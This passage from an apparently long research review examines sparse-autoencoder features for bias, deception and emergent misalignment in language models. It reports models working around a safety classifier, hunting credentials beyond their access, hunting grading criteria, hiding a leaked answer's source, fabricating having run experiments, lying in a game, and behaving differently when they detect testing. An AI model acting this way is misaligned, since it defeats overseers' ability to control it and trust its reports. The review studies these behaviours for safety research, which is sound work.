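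This is strong evidence that the feature links race to expected violence, though the effect sizes should be interpreted with some caution. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on a separate set of notes. Their steering formula also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, and this omission alone can change the output. The features for white patients are a useful but imperfect check on both problems, because they came from later layers. The candidates in the middle layer were unsuitable because they also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell".

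None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. In one case, the smaller model changed its answer from "no" to "yes" and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so these explanations are justifications after the fact. The experiment doesn't show what a model would write if it reasoned first. But a doctor couldn't have told from these explanations that race had changed the assessment, while the SAE feature revealed the link.

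Ahsan and Wallace then set the feature to zero to see whether the bias went away. They had the models write a short description of a fictional patient with a given condition, and counted how often the patient was Black. They compared zeroing the feature with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Unedited | With instruction | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
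| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction in all three cases. Ahsan and Wallace consider this only weak evidence of practical value, because the task is contrived and they picked conditions on which the feature activates strongly.

A more realistic test used real notes, each in two copies that differed in whether the patient was described as Black or white, and the model had to say whether the patient was at risk of a condition. Another test used 100 pairs of cases in which the model had to decide whether to offer pain medication. Race made a small but statistically significant difference in every task. The largest difference, for fibroids in the 9-billion-parameter model, was enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 62%. The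 direction of the difference varied, and on pain medication the smaller model favored Black patients.

Ahsan and Wallace set to zero every feature they could find for race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The racial gap didn't change in three of the five tests. It shrank by about a tenth for fibroids and a sixth for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Removing such features from five layers at once had no greater effect on the models' answers. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to link it to white patients.

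Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is fairly localized in simple tasks but mixed up with clinical concepts in realistic ones. If so, removing the rest of the bias would require removing medical information the model needs. Someone would also have to decide whether each clinical feature was a proxy for race, which is the kind of judgment the SAE was supposed to make easier.

The result may also depend on whether the model has to choose the patient's race. It does when inventing a patient, and a feature for African American ethnicity directly affects that choice. When the note already states the race, earlier layers may have passed its influence on to the rest of the text before the edit is applied. Zeroing a feature can also leave part of its direction in other features. If either explanation is right, the result is less discouraging for SAEs in general, because a different edit might work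 better.

The experiments cover two models from one family, records from a single hospital and only two racial groups. Within those limits, the features were much more useful for exposing a bias than for removing it. On the realistic tasks, a one-sentence instruction reduced bias more than the features did.

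## Features for deception, secrecy and rule-breaking

Ahsan and Wallace's race features were better at exposing a bias than at removing it. Research on deception shows a similar gap between reading SAE features and steering with them. Reading a feature means checking whether it activates while the model works, without changing anything. A feature that can make a model lie when steered may be inactive when the model lies without steering.

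Reading features is especially attractive for detecting deception because the text alone often doesn't reveal whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake.

### Single examples from Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published several demonstrations in which clamping a single feature made Claude 3 Sonnet deceive, flatter, write dangerous code or become more honest.

| Clamped feature | Strength (multiple of observed maximum) | Result |
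|---|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | 5 | The model planned, in a scratchpad for its reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | It lavishly praised someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Unsafe code | 5 | It wrote a program that could write past the end of its allotted memory |
| Backdoors | Not stated | It wrote a hidden way into a program and named a variable `socket_backdoor` |
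| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2 | It admitted that it could not forget a word |
| Openness and honesty | Not stated | It also answered accurately about the word |

The last two rows come from a case study on correcting deception. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer can't do on request, and the unsteered model claimed to have done it. One of the features active just before this answer was a feature for internal conflict, which fires on passages about people who are torn. When the researchers clamped it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget information.

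The result is striking but hard to interpret. The feature may have been active because the model represented a conflict between the request and the truth, and amplifying the feature brought that conflict into the answer. Or the feature may promote confession in any circumstances, because people in stories who are torn tend to explain what is troubling them. One prompt isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The lie was also mild, since a user who asks a chatbot to forget a word may want it to play along.

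Examples like these show that a feature can cause a behavior on at least one prompt, but not how often the behavior occurs, what happens on other prompts, or whether a different feature at the same strength would have had the same effect.

These results also don't show that Claude 3 Sonnet uses the secrecy feature when it lies without steering. That feature's strongest activations include passages about covert operations and anonymous donations, and a person who gives anonymously isn't lying. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different, and they say their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

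### Trying to stop lies in a game

A more direct test is to turn down the deception features of a model that lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game adapted from Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. Each model received a transcript of five finished rounds and had to give a speech in the sixth. The model secretly led the smaller faction, which would win if the other players elected the model president. Two players demanded to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. All 38 models in the study lied at least once, though some played only a few times and Grok 3 lied in only two of ten games.

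The steering experiments used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers hand-picked more than 100 features with labels related to deception, dishonesty, scheming, concealment and identity. On Goodfire's dashboard, a setting of −1 suppresses a feature completely and +1 maximizes it. The factions were called Snails and Slugs to keep politics out of the experiments.

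Turning a feature labeled as deceptive all the way down never stopped the model from lying. With "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1, the model falsely claimed to be a Snail. With "deceptive or manipulative tricks", it lied at −1 and became incoherent at +1. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the dashboard worked for at least one concrete topic.

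The appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it severely damaged the coherence of the text.
- Maximizing a feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Maximizing "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest.

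The confession feature has a label about grammar, so a search for honesty features would have missed it. Only the trickery feature had a deception label that predicted its effect on lying, and it increased lying.

This is reasonable evidence that no single deception feature can be steered to reliably prevent this lie, but much weaker evidence that the features have no effect. DeLeeuw and colleagues put the unsteered lying rate for models of this class at 90–100%, but they give no rates under steering and acknowledge that they ran few trials. They could easily have missed a feature that reduced lying from 95% to 70%.

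The game may also be a poor test of deception. The model is prompted to play "ruthlessly to win", so lying comes close to following instructions. A bluff in a board game could depend on features for games, roles or winning, and a model that bluffs well wouldn't necessarily deceive its users. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that the model may need the features responsible for lying to play the game at all, so that suppressing them breaks both. In that case, some of the incoherent outputs would come from steering that did suppress lying but left the model unable to play.

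Their results from reading features suggest another explanation. Using Gemma Scope, they examined deception features in Gemma 2 on lies from the game and on examples from an earlier experiment in which an AI stockbroker hides insider trading from its managers. Features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive on most of these lies. Only a secrecy feature fired reliably. If the Llama features were inactive too, setting them to zero could not have stopped the lie, but the study doesn't report their activations. Choosing features by attribution, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did for misaligned answers, would have been a better test.

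DeLeeuw and colleagues are more optimistic about reading many features together, without using their labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared average feature activations between prompts where it made the trade and prompts where it refused. Plots of the activations separated the two groups. But the most distinctive features included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", which may simply reflect that one group involved placing an order. The prompts were also grouped by whether the model made an illegal trade, which is different from whether it lied about it.

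### Reading features in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic now examines its models' activations as part of safety testing and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes using SAE features to read the model's activations and to steer the model. The SAE covers one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

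To monitor training, the researchers found features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded). They periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those on which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying transcripts. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired as the model searched its file system for the criteria used to score it, and the model eventually found them.

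Reading feature activations can also help separate an accident from what the model does afterwards. An early version of the model had instructions not to look at certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer to its task. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the search was a mistake. Features for cheating, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation became active afterwards.

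An active "policy violation" feature doesn't show that the model considers its action wrong. In another session, a safety classifier blocked the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script, and the model planned a workaround. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences, and its descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a judgment that doing so was wrong. This conclusion is tentative because activation verbalizers sometimes invent details.

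### Steering against destructive actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had authorized, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. To study this, Anthropic took real sessions from its own use of the model as a coding agent, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times. It then steered the model with a large set of directions to see which ones changed how often the model acted destructively.

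The panel included SAE features that looked relevant from their descriptions. It also included emotion vectors, built from stories about characters who feel a given emotion, and persona vectors, built from text by models told to adopt a given personality. Both kinds are contrastive directions. Anthropic identified three groups of directions with reliable effects, and all three consisted of emotion or persona vectors:

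- Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often.
- Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, made it deliberate more and act destructively less often.
- Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", also increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions.

Steering an agent to be less relaxed can make it safer, though a developer would probably not have thought to try it. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think, so it notices the risks. In unsteered sessions, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before comparable harmless steps, while vectors for negative emotions and careful personas were less active. The agreement between the steering results and these activations makes the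 explanation more credible than either result would alone.

### When amplifying a transgression prevents it

One rule-breaking feature, for "unsafe and risky code", fired at intervals throughout a session in which a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. The feature peaked when the model proposed tools for copying that program's memory.

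If this feature simply promoted risky actions, turning it up would produce more credential hunting and turning it down would produce less. Anthropic added the feature's direction at different strengths, both positive and negative, and had the model continue the session repeatedly. Steering in either direction reduced the hunting, but for different reasons:

- With negative steering, the model didn't consider searching for credentials and tried to do the task by ordinary means.
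- With moderate positive steering, it more often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to go on.

The effect can also reverse as steering strength increases. Anthropic reports, without publishing data, that in some other settings moderate positive steering made the bad action more common, while stronger steering suppressed it through refusals. Anthropic says that amplifying such features often suppressed the action well before the text began to degrade, so degraded output doesn't fully explain the drop.

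Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature represents both the forbidden action and disapproval of it. Weak steering mainly makes the action more salient, so the model is more likely to take it, while strong steering adds enough disapproval to trigger a refusal. To support this, Anthropic compared the direction of the "unsafe and risky code" feature with its emotion vectors and found that the ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

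The similarity is small, however. The feature has a cosine of 0.13 with each of the top three emotions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is probably not chance, because two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, like that of Phi-3 Mini, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. But each emotion alone accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). Anthropic doesn't report removing the emotional component to see whether the refusals disappear, which would test the explanation more directly.

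Two earlier results fit the idea of a dual role. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. Steering with the same model's "gender bias awareness" feature raised measured bias, which may be a milder case of the same effect. People who write about a transgression usually also say that it is wrong, so a model may learn the transgression and its condemnation together.

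The detailed evidence for the reversal is thin. Anthropic shows results for one feature on one transcript from an early version of the model, and doesn't compare them with the effect of a random direction of the same size. Disturbing the model seems unlikely to explain the refusals by itself, since most of the features that O'Brien and colleagues clamped in Phi-3 Mini made that model refuse less. It is unclear how common such reversals are.

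The pattern may also explain why no SAE features appeared among the reliable influences on destructive actions. For the emotion and persona vectors, Anthropic reported the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. A feature that made an action less common when steered in either direction would score close to zero on this measure, even if its effect was large. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

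Because a feature's effect can reverse as its strength increases, developers need to test it at several strengths. A small increase could make the model more dangerous, a larger one could make it refuse, and the turning point could differ between tasks. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during training, so developers would need to retest a strength that worked on one version of a model before using it on the next.

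### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass tests and still be unsafe. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, an AI investigator invented scenarios to provoke bad behavior. Excluding scenarios that openly referred to testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, and the model usually didn't mention it. In real coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such awareness.

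Anthropic tested whether this awareness affected behavior by steering against it with contrastive directions rather than SAE features. The researchers built three directions from pairs of prompts about recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each one at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Strange outputs stayed negligible up to about this strength. The clamps in earlier experiments used larger values, but edits at successive layers can add up in the residual stream.

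As controls, Anthropic steered with directions from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Anthropic calls these directions "random vectors", although they too are differences between prompts.

Suppressing the test-related directions made the model mention being tested less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most. Deception of users and cooperation with harmful system prompts rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Steering had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

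This is mildly reassuring, since it gives no sign that the model suppresses serious deception when it detects signs of monitoring. But the rise in cooperation with misuse has at least two possible explanations. The model may be more careful when it detects signs of a test. Alternatively, the directions may capture general wariness as well as test awareness, because text about monitoring is often text about suspicion. Removing that wariness would make a model more compliant whether or not it detected signs of a test.

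Anthropic repeated the experiment on its next model of this class, as described in its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. This time it used a strength of 0.01, a tenth of the earlier value, and five neutral control directions. It drew the 200 scenarios disproportionately from those in which the model tended to mention being tested.

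Only one direction, the one for behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced these mentions and increased misbehavior. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorization that the model couldn't verify and in bypassing approval steps. In the transcripts with the strongest effects, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning, but then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its final answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may do more to make the model act on a concern than to help it notice one.

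The controls weaken this result. Steering with the neutral directions affected overall misbehavior about as much as steering with the test-related one, or less, so the increase in misbehavior may partly come from steering of any kind. The neutral directions didn't consistently change how often the model mentioned being tested, so that effect looks specific to the test-related direction. Anthropic also acknowledges that its directions may carry other signals, and cites evidence that one of them makes the model more conversational and friendly.

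### What the SAEs missed in later models

Anthropic also investigated whether Mythos 5 took into account how its work would be graded during training. The main tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which includes an activation verbalizer. Unlike an SAE, an NLA has no fixed dictionary of features and can describe a combination of ideas in a sentence.

On a related version of the model, the NLA often found unspoken awareness of a grader in certain coding tasks, and directions built from contrasting prompts gave broadly similar results. Anthropic tried to measure this awareness with SAE features but couldn't. Anthropic suggests that the SAEs may lack the relevant features, or that its method of interpreting features was inadequate, because awareness of a grader combines several simpler ideas. The same problem had come up in the Mythos Preview analysis. When that model deleted a test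 file it had been told not to modify, a feature for self-aware rule-breaking fired, but the researchers found no feature for thinking about the grader, although the verbalizer repeatedly described such thinking.

Anthropic used contrastive directions to steer Mythos 5 away from awareness of a grader. The model became less likely to present minor choices as judgment calls, to advertise its good conduct, and to say that it had followed instructions. Its reward on these tasks also fell, which suggests that the grader had been rewarding these habits. Its solutions to the coding problems stayed much the same, and the researchers saw no egregious misbehavior.

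By September, the published analysis of activations no longer included steering. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the section on the model's internals relies on NLA readings and describes no experiments with SAE features. In one example, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The NLA reading at those words described an invented account of an experiment that never took place. Such a reading can alert a developer to a fabricated result, but an NLA can also hallucinate. Anthropic doesn't report trying to prevent the fabrication by editing the activations.

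## Misaligned persona features after harmful fine-tuning

Anthropic and DeLeeuw et al. studied lying and rule-breaking that arose somewhere in a long training process. Researchers can also create bad behavior deliberately with a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, and then look for the features that changed.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and argued for enslaving humans. When training on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, this is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked the model for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting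 a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, released in June 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026, OpenAI researchers looked for the features behind this change. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on nine subjects, including code, health, law and car maintenance, with about 6,000 examples for each. They trained some copies on correct answers and others on wrong ones.

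The researchers then asked each model 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that a grading model classified as showing malicious intent or encouraging illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0% and the insecure-code model scored 20%. Models trained on wrong advice about math, science, health or cars scored between 56% and 71%.

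To find the features responsible, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model (the version before any chat training). The search had five steps:

1. Measure each feature's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning.
2. Rank the features by how much they increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
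3. Steer the original GPT-4o by adding each feature's decoder direction at every token, with a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical length of an activation at that layer. Keep the 40 features that cause the most misalignment.
4. Try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for each of the 40, and use the highest one that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment.
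5. Subtract each of the ten from the misaligned models, under the same limit, to see whether their behavior improves.

The 10% limit on incoherence keeps features that merely break the model from scoring well in the search, but it is fairly lenient. For most fine-tuned models, the researchers accepted no more than 5% garbled or off-topic answers. They also replaced incoherent answers with new samples before computing the misalignment score, so the score covers only usable answers. At the 10% limit, a score of 57% would mean that about 51% of all the answers were misaligned.

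### The toxic persona feature

The feature with the largest effect had the tenth-largest increase in activation. In web text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable people, including war criminals, fictional villains and misogynists. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

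Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature made 57% of its answers misaligned, about as many as fine-tuning on wrong advice did. The answers read like a comic-book villain's. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, its response was unlimited control over everyone's lives. The next three features all relate to sarcasm and made 43%, 38% and 23% of answers misaligned. For the other six, the share was 15% or less.

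Subtracting the toxic persona feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. OpenAI reports that when steering is strong enough to cause misalignment, answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly, and that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

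To find out why wrong advice about cars activates a feature for villains, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with the feature and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Steering made the answers in every wrong-advice dataset more likely and those in almost every correct dataset less likely. Training on wrong advice can therefore lower the training loss by strengthening this feature, which also affects the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as robbing banks. This is good evidence for the explanation because it doesn't depend on a grader's judgment of what counts as misaligned.

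However, the feature reproduces only part of what fine-tuning does. The table gives scores from a broader set of tests.

| Behavior | GPT-4o steered with toxic persona | GPT-4o steered with sarcasm/satire | Wrong-advice models | Insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 68% | 78% | 59–79% | 33% |
| Illegal recommendations | 54% | 43% | 83–96% | 14% |
| Factual errors | 0% | 22% | 61–92% | 12% |
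| Satirical or absurd answers | 1% | 39% | 0–14% | 2% |

Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made its answers malicious but not inaccurate, even though the fine-tuning data trained models to give inaccurate answers. Subtracting the feature from a fine-tuned model may therefore stop it from saying it wants to rule the world without stopping it from giving bad medical advice.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* disputes that these models have simply adopted a toxic character. It reports that the answers of models fine-tuned on insecure code bunched near the top of the rating scale, unlike those of base models playing toxic characters. This is a reasonable challenge to the name "persona", but the steering results hold whatever the feature represents.

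### Retraining as an alternative

The simplest alternative to steering is to fine-tune the model again, this time on good examples. The researchers did this with an insecure-code model that scored 17.7%. After training on 120 examples of secure code, in 30 steps of four examples each, it scored 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5% after 35 steps, although it had nothing to do with code.

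Some other bad behaviors in the broader tests hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on a different subject seems to reduce general misalignment more than the specific behavior the harmful fine-tuning taught. The same may be true of subtracting the toxic persona feature.

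For the insecure-code model, retraining looks like the better fix because it removed nearly all of the misalignment without an SAE or a search through 1,000 features. But this model was the mildest case. Steering removed misalignment less completely in the model trained on bad legal information, and comparing the two methods on that model would be more informative about which handles severe misalignment better.

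Harmless data can also make a model more misaligned. A version of GPT-4o without safety training had a misalignment score of 7% before any of these experiments, partly because it sometimes recommended suicide to people with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data raised the score to as much as three times that level. A developer would therefore need to test a retrained model as carefully as a steered one.

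### Restoring the helpful assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. It uses the same method, but keeps the steering strength at 0.4 and turns features up to try to improve the misaligned models.

The feature whose activation fell most was also the best at re-aligning the models. Turning it up reduced misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model. Turning up any of the other re-aligning features made the models less coherent.

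OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" feature. It fires on instructional and explanatory writing in web text, and in chats it fires most strongly at the marker that opens each assistant turn. Several other re-aligning features relate to giving advice or answering questions.

Many of these features had little effect when OpenAI turned them down in the original model, whereas steering the misaligned persona features could both cause and reduce misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic persona as a driver of misalignment and the assistant persona as protection against it. A model may need its usual persona to avoid adopting a harmful one, but partly weakening that persona isn't enough to make the model misaligned.

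OpenAI reports no tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding under this steering, so the result doesn't show that the repair is free of side effects. Turning the feature up made answers "clear, neutral, practical advice", while turning it down made them creative and whimsical, so a user who asked for a poem might get something plainer and more practical than they wanted.

The change in tone also makes the misalignment score harder to interpret. The subtly wrong answers used for fine-tuning are already clear, neutral and practical. One recommends a daily aspirin before the sauna to prevent nosebleeds, although aspirin thins the blood. The score measures malice, so a steered model could give this advice politely and still count as aligned.

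### Tests on open-weight models

Outside researchers can't repeat the GPT-4o experiments because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights. A 2025 search in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B found similar features, including ones for villains, psychological manipulation and sarcasm. Setting ten such features to zero in each model reduced misalignment considerably but didn't eliminate it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the search to four models. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on the same subject, one with good answers and one with subtly harmful ones, and compared the copies. The comparison excludes changes caused by the subject alone, such as medical features becoming more active after any training on medicine.

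For each model, they chose about 30 features whose descriptions seemed relevant from the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject. They steered with each one and had GPT-4o mini grade 30 answers to each of eight questions. Like OpenAI, they allowed at most 10% incoherent answers when inducing misalignment. The table shows the feature they list as strongest for each model.

| Model | Feature turned up | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
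|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 9.6% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 2.5% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 9.6% | 26.7% |

The 62% result is an outlier. Steering caused more misalignment than fine-tuning in the two Gemma models, but less in Llama and Qwen. (The paper's summary gives a lower fine-tuning rate for Llama, 22.9%, which is for the model trained on medical advice. Those trained on legal and security advice had higher rates.) The steered Gemma 3 also sometimes labeled its cruel plans as hypothetical, which makes the result a little less alarming.

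Only 25 of the 126 chosen features could induce coherent misalignment. To test whether arbitrary features would have the same effect, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that had shifted most. These caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. This control rules out steering alone as the cause of misalignment in those three models, but Vetter and colleagues don't report it for Gemma 3, where the largest effect occurred.

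In the control, a large change in activation was also a poor guide to a feature's effect. The random features had all shifted strongly, but almost none were effective for steering, and a feature's rank didn't predict its effect. The feature descriptions were more useful here, although they had misled researchers in several earlier experiments.

Vetter and colleagues subtracted features from the misaligned models to suppress misaligned answers. The next table shows a feature that worked well in each model, with the percentage of misaligned answers before and after steering.

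| Model | Feature turned down | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | AI colonization briefing | 35.0% → 4.2% | 25.4% → 8.8% | 27.1% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal declarations | 27.5% → 0.4% | 16.7% → 0.4% | 18.8% → 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 22.9% → 2.9% | 23.8% → 2.1% | 27.1% → 8.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 25.4% → 4.2% | 21.3% → 5.0% | 26.7% → 11.7% |

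These reductions are large but probably somewhat overstated. Vetter and colleagues report results at the best strength for each feature and subject, measured on the same eight questions used to choose it. They also relaxed the coherence limit where a misaligned model already exceeded it. In the Llama model trained on bad security advice, 22.9% of the steered answers were incoherent, up from 17.9%.

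The best feature for causing misalignment was often not the best for removing it. Turning up the "AI colonization briefing" feature made only 4.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, yet turning it down reduced misalignment more effectively overall than turning down the jailbreak persona feature. In Gemma 2, turning up "prescriptive gender morality" made 35% of answers misaligned, but turning it down in the model trained on legal advice lowered the rate only from 16.7% to 14.6%. A developer who wants to suppress a behavior therefore needs to test suppression directly.

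Turning up features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment, as it had in GPT-4o. In the models trained on bad medical advice, turning up a feature for statements about the assistant's role lowered Llama's misalignment rate to 1.7%, and turning up one for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered Gemma 2's to 1.3%.

### Why steering looks stronger here

Changing one feature often removed most of the misalignment caused by harmful fine-tuning. In contrast, turning down deception features never reliably stopped Llama from lying in a game, and removing every known race feature left most of the racial gap in clinical answers. Steering probably worked better here because the misalignment was easier to undo, rather than because the features were better.

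Fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples produced the misalignment, and 120 good examples were enough to reverse it in the insecure-code model. Misalignment this shallow may respond to many kinds of intervention. An SAE may not even be necessary, since *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that a single persona direction controls emergent misalignment in Qwen 2.5 models. Racial associations in medical text, by contrast, may be harder to change because they presumably come from many documents and overlap with real clinical knowledge.

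Comparing the model with a copy from before the harmful fine-tuning also helped, because it let OpenAI narrow 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates that it could test one by one. DeLeeuw and colleagues had no such comparison and chose deception features by their labels. But the random features that failed in the open-weight models show that the comparison only provides a shortlist, and that much of the success comes from the selection that follows.

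The features may also work so well because they control a general tone. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their features. Villain features fired on stories about dark characters and domination, while sarcasm features fired on mocking text about almost anything. A feature that changes the voice of every answer will strongly affect answers to open-ended questions about ruling the world, but it may have much less effect on a behavior that depends on a particular fact or decision.

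Finally, these experiments measured fewer side effects of steering. O'Brien and colleagues discovered the damage from their refusal feature by giving the steered model exams, while the persona experiments relied mainly on coherence. Vetter and colleagues told their grader that a completely incorrect answer can still receive full marks for coherence, so a steered model could lose much of its knowledge and stay within the coherence limit.

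The fine-tuning data were also artificial. Vetter and colleagues produced coherent misalignment, in up to 10.8% of answers, by fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from human-written web documents. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not produce it, even when they strongly activated the harmful features. OpenAI's researchers likewise found that human-written data caused misalignment mainly in models that also became incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in those models. Steering may work less well on misalignment that arises in other ways.

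### Models with no clean earlier version

A developer may not have a clean copy of the model to compare with. If misaligned behavior develops gradually during the main training, an earlier version of the model will also have less knowledge and a different writing style, so thousands of harmless features will have changed as well.

The comparison also requires questions that bring out the bad behavior. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that having these questions is an advantage, and repeated their ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features were all in the top 75, so someone reading the feature descriptions could have found them. But the new ranking still used the model from before fine-tuning, and testing a feature's effect still requires knowing which behavior to look for.

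Without a clean copy of the model, researchers can use attribution to compare its good and bad responses, provided that someone has already caught it misbehaving. They can also reuse features from earlier cases. The toxic persona feature worked in several differently trained versions of GPT-4o, and Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found in *Intrinsic Guardrails* that models' representations of personality traits stay highly stable after harmful fine-tuning. A direction from a healthy model might therefore work in a related model that has been corrupted.

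Reusing features is less promising for new kinds of misbehavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it more often sabotaged oversight and confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have. The toxic persona feature was more active than in a model that hadn't learned to cheat, which would have been a useful warning. But turning up that feature in the original GPT-4o didn't increase the false answers about tools, while turning up a separate deception feature did. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona feature could easily have left this dishonesty in place.

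## Features for dangerous knowledge and toxic content

A developer may want a model to be unable to answer dangerous questions, rather than to recognize and refuse them. Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. With an SAE, the obvious approach is to find the features for a harmful topic and suppress them. The same approach might stop a model from producing toxic language.

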